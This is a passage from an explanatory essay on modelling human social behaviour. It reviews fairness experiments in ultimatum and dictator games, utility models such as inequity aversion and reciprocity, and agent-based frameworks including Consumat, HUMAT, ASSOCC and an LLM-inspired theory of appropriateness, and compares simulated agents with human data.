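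The estimates also depended on the task. The average α was 0.63 when researchers inferred it from games in which both players made choices, but 0.12 when one person chose between ways of dividing money. If α measured only a dislike of having less than others, it should not depend on who caused the inequality. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that the higher figure also reflects a wish to repay unkind treatment.

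### Intentions and alternatives

*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) models people as helping those who are kind to them and hurting those who are unkind. How kind an action is depends on what the person could have done instead. Rabin measures kindness by taking the difference between what a player gives and the midpoint of the most and the least they could have given, then dividing it by the range.

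Suppose a proposer offers €2 out of €10 when the only alternative was an equal split. The responder could have received €2 or €5, so the midpoint is €3.50 and the offer's kindness is (2 − 3.5)/3 = −0.5. If the only alternative was to offer nothing, the midpoint is €1 and the kindness of the same offer is (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5.

A player's utility is then:

$$U_i = x_i + k_j(1 + k_i)$$

Here *k<sub>j</sub>* is how kind the player believes the other is being, and *k<sub>i</sub>* is the player's own kindness. When *k<sub>j</sub>* is negative, being unkind in return raises the player's utility. The kindness terms do not grow with the sum of money, so the model predicts fewer refusals at high stakes, which is what Andersen and colleagues found.

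Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether alternatives matter. Proposers could keep eight points and offer two, or choose one other division, which varied from game to game. Responders refused the offer of two points at these rates:

| Proposer's alternative (proposer/responder) | Refusals of the 8/2 offer |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| None (8/2 was the only option) | 18% |
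| 10/0 | 9% |

The offer had the same payoffs in every row, so inequity aversion predicts the same refusal rate, but the actual rates differed by a factor of five. Rabin's measure does better, but it gives the offer a kindness of −0.5 whether the alternative was 5/5 or 2/8, although far fewer people refused when it was 2/8. They presumably didn't blame the proposer for not choosing the smaller share.

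Unkind intentions cannot explain every refusal, however, since 18 percent of responders refused even when the proposer had no choice. Sally Blount (1995) found something similar by telling some responders that a computer had set the offer at random. These responders still demanded about $1.20 out of $10 on average, compared with $2.91 when the offer came from a person who stood to gain.

Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out to keep the formula usable. Rabin's utilities depend on what players believe about each other's beliefs. His original model covers only two-player games with simultaneous moves, so it can't handle a market with nine proposers. Some later models combine both motives by adding reciprocity terms to the inequity-aversion formula.

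### Relative shares

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC: A Theory of Equity, Reciprocity, and Competition*, also leave out intentions. In their model, people care about their own payoff and their share of the total, and they dislike moving away from an equal share. This explains most ultimatum offers and refusals in much the same way as inequity aversion does.

The two models differ when there are more than two players. Suppose someone has €5 and can decide whether two other people get €5 each, or one gets €10 and the other nothing. The decider has a third of the money either way, so Bolton and Ockenfels predict indifference. With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.3, the inequity-aversion formula gives the unequal division a utility of 5 − 0.5 × 5/2 − 0.3 × 5/2 = 3, compared with 5 for the equal one.

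Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004) asked people to choose between divisions of this kind. Inequity aversion predicted the choices better than relative shares did, but two simpler motives, making the total as large as possible and helping whoever had least, explained much of its success. A preference for larger totals can increase inequality, so neither formula includes everything people care about when they divide money.

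### Norms, guilt and regret

People may also make fair offers because they think others expect them to. In this account, they care about following the norm, and payoffs matter only because the norm refers to them. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) measured norms by asking people to rate how socially appropriate various choices in the dictator game were. They paid participants for matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed instead of their own opinions. The ratings helped predict how dictators' choices changed between versions of the game, including changes that models based only on payoffs miss.

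Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) looked for a general willingness to follow rules. Participants guided a figure across a screen with several red traffic lights. They lost money while they waited at the lights and faced no penalty for walking on. Those who waited longer gave more in a separate dictator game. No other player gained from their waiting, so a dislike of unequal payoffs can't explain the link.

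A related motive is guilt at disappointing someone's expectations. *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) compares this guilt with inequity aversion in a game where one player decides whether to trust another, who can then share the proceeds. When Stringhi doubled the first player's initial money, the rate of sharing fell from 44.1 to 20.3 percent. Inequity aversion predicts this, since the second player has less reason to give to someone richer. But players also expected less sharing, so some may also have felt less guilty about keeping the money.

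Virginia Dignum lists the wish to avoid regret among the motives of a social agent. This motive explains offers better than refusals. A proposer may regret offering too little and losing everything, or offering too much and later learning that less would have been enough. Marcel Zeelenberg and Jane Beattie (1997) found that proposers offered less when they expected to learn the smallest amount the responder would have accepted. A responder who already knows the offer and the consequences of refusing does not face the proposer's uncertainty.

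### Learning without a taste for fairness

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev (1995) explained the results of ultimatum games with a model in which players care only about money but don't maximise it. Each player starts with a tendency towards every possible action. When an action earns money, its tendency grows by the amount earned, and the chance of choosing each action is proportional to its tendency.

Suppose a responder offered €1 out of €10 starts with a tendency of 5 to accept and 5 to refuse. Accepting once earns €1 and raises the tendency to accept to 6, so the chance of accepting again rises only from 50 to 55 percent. A proposer with tendencies of 5 to offer €1 and 5 to offer €4 learns much faster. If an offer of €4 is accepted, the proposer earns €6, and the chance of repeating the offer rises from 50 to 69 percent. Proposers can therefore learn to avoid low offers before responders learn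 to accept them. In simulations, the same learning process quickly reached the selfish prediction in the market with nine proposers, as people did.

The process does not explain why responders refuse low offers to begin with. Roth and Erev based the starting tendencies partly on how people first played, so the model already included the fairness of the first round. People plausibly bring habits from daily life, where refusing a bad deal often leads to a better one, but those habits would have to be subtle enough to make them respond differently to an 8/2 offer when the alternative was 5/5 than when it was 10/0.

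Responders also don't learn quite as the model requires. David Cooper and Glenn Dutcher (2011) combined data from repeated ultimatum games and found that, with experience, responders accepted moderate offers more often but the lowest offers less often. A player who responded only to earnings would gradually accept more of both kinds of offer.

### Dictators who can take

John List (2007) gave each of two players $5 and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5 to share. Seventy-one percent of the dictators gave something. When dictators could also take $1 from the other player, only 35 percent gave. When they could take up to $5, only 10 percent gave, and the average dictator took $2.48.

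If dictators care only about the final payoffs, someone who prefers giving $1 to keeping everything should still prefer it when they can also take money. They might prefer taking to either option, but dislike of inequality gives them no reason to, because they already have more than the other player. List's result therefore contradicts all models based only on final payoffs, including inequity aversion.

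This result does not show that the dictators were selfish, because *Homo economicus* would have taken the full $5, about twice what they took on average. A norm can explain both findings. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the least generous option, but decent when the dictator could have taken $5. Dictators may be giving up money to think well of themselves, or to have the experimenter think well of them.

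### Confusion in public-goods games

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West (2013) argued that much apparent cooperation is a mistake. Some of their participants played a public-goods game without knowing that it involved other people. They put money into a "black box" that paid out by the same rules, and they contributed about as much as people who knew they were in a group. In a later experiment with Claire El Mouden, people who knew they were playing with computers still contributed more when the computers did, even though no one else could benefit.

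This is a serious problem for anyone who infers generosity directly from contributions. James Andreoni (1995) had already tried to separate the two causes, and concluded that about half of the cooperating players were confused, while the other half understood the game and gave out of kindness. Estimates of α and β from such games may therefore reflect a good deal of confusion.

Confusion is a less plausible explanation in the ultimatum game, where the responder chooses between two known payoffs. Henrich and colleagues also note that students often don't change their behaviour systematically when they repeat the same experiment. Confusion also can't easily explain why responders accept an offer when the proposer had one alternative but refuse the same offer when the proposer had a different one. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) reviewed evidence from many kinds of experiment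 and concluded that a large majority of people have some sort of social preferences and only a minority are purely selfish.

### Does inequity aversion give up maximisation?

Inequity aversion drops only the assumption that agents are selfish, which the rational-agent model never required. Fehr and Schmidt state that they "do not relax the rationality assumption", and their responder still picks the option with the higher utility. This makes the formula easy to build into software, and computer scientists have used it in learning agents. Roth and Erev's players, by contrast, care only about their own money but do not maximise anything.

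Andreoni and John Miller (2002) tested whether generous people choose consistently. Their 176 participants made a series of dictator choices in which a token given away might be worth three times as much to the recipient as to the giver, or only a third as much. About 98 percent of participants made choices consistent, or very nearly consistent, with maximising some utility function. Fewer than a quarter were perfectly selfish.

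The experiments with changing alternatives are harder to reconcile with maximisation. A dictator who gives $1 when taking is impossible, but keeps everything when taking is possible, has no fixed ranking of the payoffs. Rabin restores consistency by making utility depend on beliefs about intentions, and a norm-follower can be consistent if breaking the norm lowers their utility. Both approaches abandon the assumption that a player's utility depends only on how much money each person ends up with. To predict whether someone will refuse €2, a modeller then needs to know who made the offer, what else they could have offered, and what people in that society expect.

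## How do social-agent frameworks combine these features?

An inequity-averse responder cares about fairness in every choice and always picks the option it likes best. People also follow habits, copy their neighbours and settle for what is good enough. A model that includes all of these behaviours needs a rule for when an agent uses each one, and social-agent frameworks differ mainly in that rule.

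Suppose Ana usually drives to work. Her colleague Ben cycles past her house every morning and has offered to ride with her. A rational agent would compare driving with cycling, including how much she values Ben's company, and choose the better option. In most social-agent frameworks, Ana would not make this comparison on some mornings.

Early frameworks added norms to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Mercuur (2021), in *Simulating Human Routines*, mentions EMIL-A, which models how norms emerge in a society, and BOID, which models how an agent uses them. BOID adds obligations to the BDI agent. Suppose that Ana wants to drive to work, but her employer requires staff to leave their cars at home on Fridays. BOID stores her desire and her obligation separately, and the designer decides which store takes priority, so one type of agent always acts on its desires and another on its obligations.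 Dignum and colleagues objected that modellers had added norms in many improvised ways, because the agents lacked the other social features that norms depend on.

### Recognising the situation first

The context-first architecture that Dignum and Dignum proposed in 2020 works in four steps:

1. The agent filters what is going on around it and looks for a social context that it knows.
2. If it finds one, it does whatever is standard in that context.
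3. If the context is unclear, unfamiliar or unusual, it deliberates, using its motives, values and current goals.
4. After acting, it adjusts all its parts according to how well the behaviour worked in that context.

On an ordinary morning, Ana recognises the start of a working day and gets into her car. Norms have already shaped this standard behaviour, so she doesn't think about them. If Ben turns up at her door with a spare helmet, the morning no longer fits the pattern and she has to deliberate.

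At this point, Ana's choice depends on which of her values has priority. In their 2014 paper, Dignum and colleagues treat each value as a way of ranking situations, so cycling ranks above driving for environmental friendliness but below it for comfort. They expect people to consult their values explicitly mainly for decisions with lasting consequences, such as buying a house. A simple trigger is enough for lunch. At about 12:30 a hungry employee goes to the canteen, partly from habit and partly because colleagues are going too.

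The agent's inner needs also direct its attention in the first step. A lonely agent looks for occasions to meet friends or family instead of waiting for one. If Ana has felt isolated at work, she may suggest cycling together before Ben does.

Ana does not maximise anything when she follows standard behaviour. Dignum and Dignum don't specify how she should weigh motives and values when she deliberates, so a programmer could use an expected-utility calculation for that step. They also don't specify how closely a morning must resemble earlier ones to count as familiar. Ana would drive off while Ben stands at the door if the standard were loose, and would deliberate whenever it rains if it were strict. They present the design as a first step that researchers still have to test.

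### Habits that compete

In a doctoral thesis that Virginia Dignum co-supervised, Mercuur looks more closely at how standard behaviour forms and breaks down. The thesis builds on social practice theory, a branch of sociology that studies shared activities such as commuting or cooking instead of individual choices. Mercuur describes human routines as habitual, social and interconnected.

Ana's drive to work is habitual because a weekday morning triggers it without her thinking about it. It is social because she and her colleagues share expectations about travel, for example that drivers offer lifts when it rains. It is interconnected because she drops her son at school on the way and shops on the way home, so giving up the car would disrupt both.

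In a model of this kind, each repetition in the same context strengthens a habit. When no habit is strong enough to determine her choice, Ana deliberates by comparing the options against her values. Telling her about carbon emissions has little effect while she is acting out of habit, because she is not comparing the options. In an earlier simulation of people who habitually ate meat, Mercuur found that a vegetarian week at a place they already visited could break the habit. The new habit then influenced what they ate at home.

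Psychologists disagree about whether an old habit fades or persists underneath when a new one replaces it. The question is hard to settle because both possibilities can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Ana's driving habit has a strength of 0.6 and a campaign for cycling gives her a cycling habit of 0.8. She will go on cycling whether her driving habit stays at 0.6 or fades to 0.2.

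Now suppose the campaign promotes both cycling and the train, and she alternates between them, so each new habit reaches only 0.4. She returns to her car if the driving habit has persisted, because it is still the strongest, but not if it has faded. Mercuur simulated commuters and found that the two theories should give different results when people have several alternatives to driving. Social scientists could then run the same comparison with real commuters.

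### Switching between four ways of choosing

The Consumat framework gives its agents four ways of choosing and two thresholds that determine which one they use. Jager, Janssen and Vlek (1999), in *Consumats in a commons dilemma*, describe agents that check whether their needs are satisfied and whether recent results matched their expectations:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfied** | Repeat the last choice | Imitate similar agents |
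| **Dissatisfied** | Deliberate about all options | Compare with similar agents |

Later versions call the comparison "inquiring". Unlike an imitator, an agent that inquires works out what it would gain by copying the others.

Satisfaction of each need runs from 0 to 1. In the original model the agents harvest a shared resource, such as fish, and have two needs, subsistence and leisure. Each need has diminishing returns, so the first fish adds more than the tenth. The agent combines the two levels, *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub>, into a single one:

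$$S = S_1^{\gamma}\, S_2^{1-\gamma}$$

The weight γ represents the importance of the first need. Because the formula multiplies the two levels, satisfying one need cannot make up for leaving the other completely unsatisfied.

Suppose Ana's needs are comfort and company, with equal weights. Driving gives her 0.8 for comfort and 0.3 for company, so her overall satisfaction is √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.49. Cycling with Ben would give her 0.5 for comfort and 0.7 for company, for an overall satisfaction of about 0.59. If her minimum acceptable satisfaction is 0.45, she is satisfied and keeps driving without discovering that cycling would suit her better. If her minimum is 0.55, she deliberates, switches to the bicycle and then repeats that choice every day.

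The agent becomes uncertain when the gap between what it expected and what it got exceeds its tolerance. If roadworks make the drive much longer than Ana expected, she looks to colleagues in similar circumstances. With the lower minimum she copies them, while with the higher one she works out whether copying them would satisfy her better than driving does.

In the original model, a deliberating consumat considers 17 ways of dividing the day between work and leisure, from 0 to 16 hours of work, and picks the one with the highest expected satisfaction. It looks only a limited number of steps ahead and assumes that the others will keep harvesting as before. Consumats use a "good enough" standard to decide whether to think, but once they do, they look for the best option, whereas Simon's satisficer would take the first one with an expected satisfaction above 0.55.

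The 1999 model has no separate component for norms. Norms influence the agent only through what it sees others do. The agent remembers what its options yielded and what similar agents chose, but its needs and their weights stay fixed.

Switching strategies affects the whole group. When Jager and colleagues made their agents more uncertain, the agents imitated one another more, became more optimistic about future harvests and adapted less as the resource shrank. As a result, they harvested more, as people do in comparable laboratory experiments. The framework is also small enough to use in teaching. In the Computational Model Library's *Consumats on a network*, which accompanies a textbook by Marco Janssen, shoppers use the same four strategies to choose between products.

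### Mixed feelings and conversation

Wander Jager later worked on a more social successor, HUMAT, with Patrycja Antosz and others. In *The Humat*, Jager and Antosz trace it to SMARTEES, a European Union project that modelled social innovations in cities. Residents argue with one another about such innovations, whereas a consumat can copy its neighbours but can't try to change their minds.

HUMAT agents have three kinds of need: to have pleasant and practical experiences, to fit in with the people they know, and to act on their values. An option that satisfies some needs and frustrates others causes dissonance. Suppose Ana scores driving at +0.6 for comfort and −0.5 for its effect on the environment. The two scores nearly cancel out, so her dissonance is high. If she scored the environmental effect at only −0.1, she would drive with little dissonance.

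An agent whose dissonance exceeds its tolerance turns to its social network. If Ana's comfort conflicts with her values, she asks someone for information, perhaps whether Ben's route is as unpleasant as she imagines. If she is content with driving but most of her friends cycle, she tries to persuade one of them, such as Ben, to travel by car instead. Agents still maximise by choosing the option they rate higher overall, but their ratings depend on whom they have talked to and what they learned.

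A modeller must also decide what agents know about one another. According to a comment in its code, the *Dialogue tool of the INCITE-DEM*, a version of HUMAT published on Modeling Commons, covers only behaviour that others can observe. Ben can see Ana's car, but not how she would vote on a new cycle lane. To include hidden behaviour, the modeller would need another way to represent what agents know about their contacts, because this knowledge affects whom they ask and whom they try to persuade.

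HUMAT relies on dissonance to start conversations, so recent doubts about Festinger's explanation of his experiments are relevant to the framework. It would still hold if people with mixed feelings seek advice for some other reason, but it would have a more serious problem if they didn't seek advice at all.

### Needs that run down

In 2020 Frank Dignum led a group that built ASSOCC, the Agent-based Social Simulation of the Coronavirus Crisis. In ASSOCC, contact between the simulated people depends on what they decide to do, including whether they obey a lockdown. Many epidemic models instead take the rate of contact as an input.

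ASSOCC agents have many needs, including health, income, belonging, autonomy and compliance with rules. Each need drains over time, like a leaking tank, and some activities refill it. Several times a day, the agent estimates how the available activities would affect its needs and picks the one it expects to satisfy them most overall. Values determine how important each need is, and norms influence the choice through the needs to comply and to conform.

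Invented figures illustrate how this makes Ana change her mind. Suppose driving raises her comfort by up to 0.3, while cycling with Ben raises her sense of belonging by up to 0.4 and lowers her comfort by 0.2. No tank can hold more than 1. On Monday her belonging is at 0.9 and her comfort at 0.6. The net gain is 0.3 from driving and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 from cycling, so she drives. By Thursday her belonging has leaked to 0.4 and her comfort has reached 0.9. The net gain is now only 0.1 from driving and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from cycling, so she cycles.

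Ana compares her options every time, so she needs no special trigger to deliberate. Only how well each need is satisfied has changed, not her values. The same mechanism can explain why people obey a lockdown at first and break it later. As an agent's sense of belonging declines, it eventually expects more satisfaction from visiting a friend than from complying.

### What does a person like me do here?

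Consumats, HUMAT agents and ASSOCC agents all score options at some point. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory of human behaviour in which people do not score outcomes. The group, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, developed the theory's account of norms further in a March 2026 paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*.

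They model a person as an actor with something like a large language model in the brain. The actor often chooses by answering three questions, which Leibo and colleagues adapt from earlier work on decision making:

1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. How does someone like me usually act in these circumstances?

Each answer is a piece of text that becomes part of the context for the next question. In the formal model, the person receives an observation *o* and builds up a series of intermediate texts *z*<sup>(1)</sup> to *z*<sup>(*K*)</sup> before producing an action *a*. The network *p* supplies each text:

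$$z^{(k)} \sim p\big(\cdot \mid \phi_k(o, z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(k-1)})\big)$$

The function φ<sub>*k*</sub> turns everything so far into a prompt, for example by adding one of the three questions. The symbol ~ means that the network draws its answer at random, with likelier continuations coming up more often. Some of the texts come from memory instead, where the actor retrieves whatever is most similar to a query. A final prompt gives the action:

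$$a \sim p\big(\cdot \mid \phi_\pi(o, z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)})\big)$$

The actor then stores the whole episode in memory.

Suppose Ana sees Ben at the door with his bicycle and remembers telling him that she wanted more exercise. She interprets the situation as a friendly invitation and sees herself as someone who keeps her word, so the likely continuation is that she cycles. If she also remembers a nine o'clock meeting with an important client, the likely continuation is that she drives. She doesn't need a memory that people don't carry cars indoors, because the network already contains that sort of common knowledge.

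Quick and careful decisions use the same process, but a quick one is a short completion and a careful one is a long chain of intermediate texts. A long chain tends to follow when the network gives similar probabilities to incompatible actions. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the difference between quick and careful decisions with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The quick completion is that the ball costs 10 cents, but working through the equations gives the correct answer of 5 cents.

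Ana does not maximise utility here, although the model involves other kinds of optimisation. Her memory returns the closest match to a query, and engineers train language models to minimise errors in predicting text. Neither calculation ranks the consequences of driving and cycling.

### How the theory explains norms

Leibo and colleagues define a convention as behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Their formal test is to edit an actor's memories and check whether its behaviour changes. For example, Ana may remember her colleagues driving to work. If she is sensitive to convention, she becomes more likely to cycle as a modeller replaces more of those memories with ones of colleagues cycling.

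A sanction is an expression of approval or disapproval, such as a frown or a fine. A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it among people who are mostly strangers. By this definition, an agreement between Ana and Ben to cycle on Tuesdays is a convention but not a norm. Sanctions also influence bystanders. If Ana hears a colleague complain about people who drive short distances, she learns something about commuting even if the complaint isn't about her.

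The theory aims to explain five facts about norms:

- **They depend on context.** The situation and the person's role are both part of the prompt.
- **They are often arbitrary.** Precedent can sustain a handshake or a bow equally well.
- **People usually follow them automatically.** Familiar situations call for only a short completion, so distraction does little harm.
- **They can change quickly.** Each person who switches adds to the precedents for the new behaviour. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, a minority of about 25 percent could tip a whole group into a new convention.
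- **Sanctions support them.** People learn from approval and disapproval which behaviour fits the situation.

Some norms are explicit, such as a rule about car-free Fridays. An actor keeps such a rule in memory, and the rule has an effect only when the actor retrieves it. Other norms, such as how close to ride to another cyclist, are implicit and part of the network itself. An explicit norm can become implicit with enough repetition.

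Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of sanctions follows from their definition, which counts something as a norm only if sanctions support it. Their explanation of arbitrariness is also limited, because if precedent can support almost any norm, the theory gives little reason to expect one norm over another. It can represent both whale hunters in Lamalera who share generously and Machiguenga who offer little, but it doesn't predict that people will offer more in societies that depend more on cooperation.

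### Is rationality a local custom?

Leibo and colleagues treat rational choice as another learned series of questions: What are my options? What would follow from each? Which has the highest expected value? People use this procedure where others expect them to. A manager who can't justify a decision by its costs and benefits may face criticism, and journals may reject an economist's paper if it violates the axioms of expected utility. In other settings, a proverb or a good story may count as a better reason.

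Their main example of skill without this procedure comes from the Hadza of Tanzania, who hunt with bows they make themselves. Jacob Harris and colleagues (2021) found that expert bow makers understood some trade-offs in bow design poorly. Many justified their choices by saying it was the Hadza way. The bows are nevertheless effective and provide most of the meat the Hadza eat.

The bow example is good evidence that people can choose well without calculating. Friedman used a billiard player to make much the same point in defence of the rational-agent model. But the bow example doesn't show that what makes a good bow depends on culture. A bow that breaks fails in every society, and a person with cyclic preferences can lose money in any of them. Leibo and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that contact with the physical world can reinforce some standards of reasoning.

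Evidence from animals makes it harder to defend the strong claim that culture explains all rational choice. In 2006 Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to exchange tokens for food. When the price of one food fell, the monkeys bought more of it, as standard consumer theory predicts, though they had not learned this norm from other monkeys. Leibo and colleagues could reply that their theory concerns adults who already know a culture. In that case culture may explain the explicit procedure of listing and scoring options, but not every tendency to respond sensibly to costs.

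### Does one mechanism make a theory simple?

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory can explain whatever rational-choice theories explain, and that it is preferable because it is simpler. A rational-choice theory needs a mechanism for maximising utility and a utility function that the modeller supplies. Their theory uses only pattern completion, and preferences emerge from memory and social experience.

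Counting mechanisms is a poor way to measure simplicity, however. One could "explain" all human behaviour with a single mechanism that looks up each action in an enormous list. The inequity-aversion formula has two adjustable numbers, while a modern language model has billions, which its developers fitted to text in which people describe and judge one another's conduct. If a simulated Ana cycles to work, a modeller can't easily tell which of those billions of numbers led to her choice.

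The theory's best defence is that nobody fitted those numbers to Ana's commute. Modellers can apply the same network to apples, bicycles and offers of money, whereas economists often write a new utility function for each problem. Reusing the network would be an advantage if modellers fixed it, the memories and the questions in advance and then predicted new behaviour.

But the modeller may still supply a good deal. In one of their examples, Alice sees an apple and a banana, and her memory contains the statements that she is hungry and likes to eat apples. She eats the apple. The statement that Alice likes apples plays much the same role as a higher utility for apples and, like a utility, comes from outside the example. In a longer simulation she might form the taste from experience, which is the kind of case Leibo and colleagues have in mind.

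They also argue that fixed utilities can't explain why someone moves from rock to electronic music. George Stigler and Gary Becker had responded to this kind of objection in 1977 by proposing that listening to music builds up a person's capacity to enjoy it, so choices can change while the underlying utility function stays the same. Pattern completion may be a more natural description of the change, but it is not the only one.

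The two theories may also differ in how well they explain the same facts. Leibo and colleagues use their theory to explain Kahan's finding that people who are good with numbers are more biased about politically charged data, arguing that skilled reasoners have more ways to explain away an unwelcome result. Later researchers found no link between numerical skill and this bias. The theory could explain that as well, since skilled reasoners may also have learned a norm of trusting calculations. Because the theory can accommodate both results, it predicts neither, and a utility function has the same problem when a modeller can redescribe it at will.

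In 2024, Leibo and colleagues wrote that "A theory can only be judged by its usefulness". By that standard, they have a good case for using their theory to simulate situations for which nobody has written a formula, but their claim that it offers the simplest explanation of human behaviour is much weaker.

### Can anyone calibrate a rich model?

Virginia Dignum concedes that a full synthesis of the relevant social science would be intractable. Computing time is part of the problem. If 1,000 agents each use a language model to answer three questions four times a day, simulating a 30-day month takes 360,000 calls to the model. By contrast, a consumat that repeats yesterday's choice needs almost no computation.

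Social features can also reduce computation. Dignum and colleagues argue that an identity gives an agent ready-made roles and norms, so it can act quickly without planning. A context-first agent may therefore need less computing time than an ASSOCC agent, which weighs its needs at every step. The difference depends on how often the agent meets unfamiliar situations.

Calibration gets harder as a model gains parameters. Suppose a modeller wants to try three settings for each parameter, and each run takes one second. With four parameters there are 81 combinations, which take less than a minute and a half. With 20 parameters there are about 3.5 billion, which take about 110 years. Modellers can sample the combinations instead of trying them all, but many settings may then fit the data equally well.

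Even in simple models, it can be hard to tell from the results which assumptions about the agents are right. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households of two colours move if too few of their neighbours share their colour. Separate neighbourhoods form even when households are content to be in a local minority. Nigel Gilbert (2002) built several versions with different assumptions about why households move, and found that he could not tell from the resulting patterns which version was right.

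Mercuur uses this to argue for richer agents. Schelling's model doesn't explain why people are tolerant or how tolerance interacts with habit. If a model includes these processes, researchers can check the agents' inputs and how they decide, as well as the overall pattern. Interviews or surveys can then rule out explanations that the pattern alone can't. Jager, Antosz and colleagues (2023) likewise describe the kinds of qualitative and quantitative data that modellers can use to set up HUMAT for a real case.

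This answer works only if researchers can measure the inner processes. *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems* (Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues, 2024) reports that psychological theories of value are the most popular among modellers because they have the most data behind them. The best-known of these theories, by Shalom Schwartz, sorts values into ten groups, such as security and benevolence, based on surveys in many cultures. Melnyk and colleagues also warn that building a theory into agents does not help if the theory is wrong. Researchers have much less data on how strongly people protect beliefs that suit their identity, so a modeller who adds that feature is largely guessing.

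Leaving a feature out is also a guess, unless the modeller checks whether it matters. Jager and colleagues did this in their 1999 study by starting with consumats that followed a single rule, then adding the other rules and comparing the results with the baseline. Imitation belongs in the model if it changes how quickly the resource runs out, but if removing it doesn't affect the question being studied, the modeller can omit it and avoid having to calibrate it.

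### Which features do the frameworks include?

The table compares the frameworks on Dignum's six features of a social agent. "Yes" means the framework has a mechanism for the feature, and "planned" means its designers call for the feature without specifying how it would work.

| Framework | Beliefs may conflict | Several roles and goals | Actions shape preferences | Motives beyond wealth | Accepts "good enough" | Uses culture to judge whom to trust |
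|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-first architecture | Planned | Partly | Yes | Yes | Planned | Partly |
| Mercuur's routines | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Consumat (1999) | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| HUMAT | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| ASSOCC | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Appropriateness theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

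Most designers include motives beyond wealth, which are the easiest feature to reconcile with a utility function. Far fewer include conflicting beliefs. HUMAT agents have mixed feelings about driving, but they don't believe both that it harms the environment and that it doesn't. An actor in the appropriateness theory can hold both beliefs as separate memories and act on whichever one the situation brings to mind, much as Lewis did with his two maps of Princeton.

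## Do these models predict people better than the rational-agent model does?

A social-agent framework can include every feature on Dignum's list and still predict people badly. Researchers have to compare it with data to find out how well it predicts, and what counts as success depends on their aim.

Fitting averages, predicting individuals and predicting behaviour after a rule change are separate tasks, and a model can do well at one and badly at another. In one collection of ultimatum games, responders accepted 81 percent of first-round proposals. A model in which every responder accepts with a probability of 81 percent matches this average, but it can't identify the responders who will refuse. It also predicts the same acceptance rate if the experimenter changes the rules so that nine proposers compete for one responder.

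### Four kinds of agent in the ultimatum game

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared simulated agents with people in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Their human data came from five earlier studies and contained 5,950 proposals and replies, including 310 from first rounds. They treated each sum as 1,000 and recorded the proposer's demand, the part the proposer wants to keep.

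Their "learning *homo economicus*" is a version of Roth and Erev's selfish learner, which comes to favour the actions that have earned it money. Proposers start out equally likely to make each of eleven demands, from 0 to 1,000, and responders use the same process to learn the highest demand they will accept.

Norm agents do what they think the other player expects. A responder accepts any demand up to the average demand it has seen. A proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand that responders have refused and the highest they have accepted.

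Value agents weigh wealth against fairness. The utility of receiving an amount *r* is:

$$u(r) = -\frac{i_w}{s_w(r) + \delta} - \frac{i_f}{s_f(r) + \delta}$$

The weights *i<sub>w</sub>* and *i<sub>f</sub>* represent how important wealth and fairness are to the agent, and they add up to 2. The satisfaction of wealth, *s<sub>w</sub>*, rises from 0 when the agent gets nothing to 1 when it gets everything. The satisfaction of fairness, *s<sub>f</sub>*, is 1 at an equal split and falls to 0 at either extreme. The constant δ prevents division by zero.

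Each fraction grows quickly as the satisfaction of its value approaches zero, so the agent avoids neglecting either value completely. Without δ, a proposer that weights wealth and fairness equally demands about 586. One with weights of 1.5 for wealth and 0.5 for fairness demands about 710, and one that gives fairness at least twice the weight of wealth demands exactly half. A responder treats refusal as perfectly fair but worth no money, and accepts an offer if it has a higher utility than refusal.

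Mercuur and colleagues also considered a simple weighted sum, but it would make every proposer demand either half or everything. They chose the fractions because these produce a range of demands more like the range seen in humans.

The agents played until their behaviour settled before the simulated first round, because people presumably bring habits from earlier bargaining to the laboratory. This took about 500 rounds for the learning *homo economicus* and 15 for norm agents. Value agents don't learn, so they needed no practice.

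| Players | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Learning *homo economicus* | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Norm agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

The learning *homo economicus* roughly matched people's average demand, but its demands varied twice as much as theirs. Its proposers limited their demands only because responders refused 40 percent of them, whereas human proposers make fairly equal offers even though responders accept most of them.

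Norm agents accepted half of the demands because each responder rejected any demand above the average it had seen, and about half of all demands exceed the average. However the agents played at the start, acceptance settled at either 50 or 100 percent, neither of which is close to the human rate.

In groups that mixed value agents and norm agents, the average demand stayed realistic when up to half the agents were norm agents, because they learned from the value agents. But the acceptance rate matched people's only when there were very few norm agents.

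### Why no mixture matched all ten rounds

When people play ten rounds with changing partners, their demands rise slightly, while acceptance falls a little at first and then recovers. Mercuur and colleagues started their agents with people's first-round behaviour and checked whether the agents changed in the same way.

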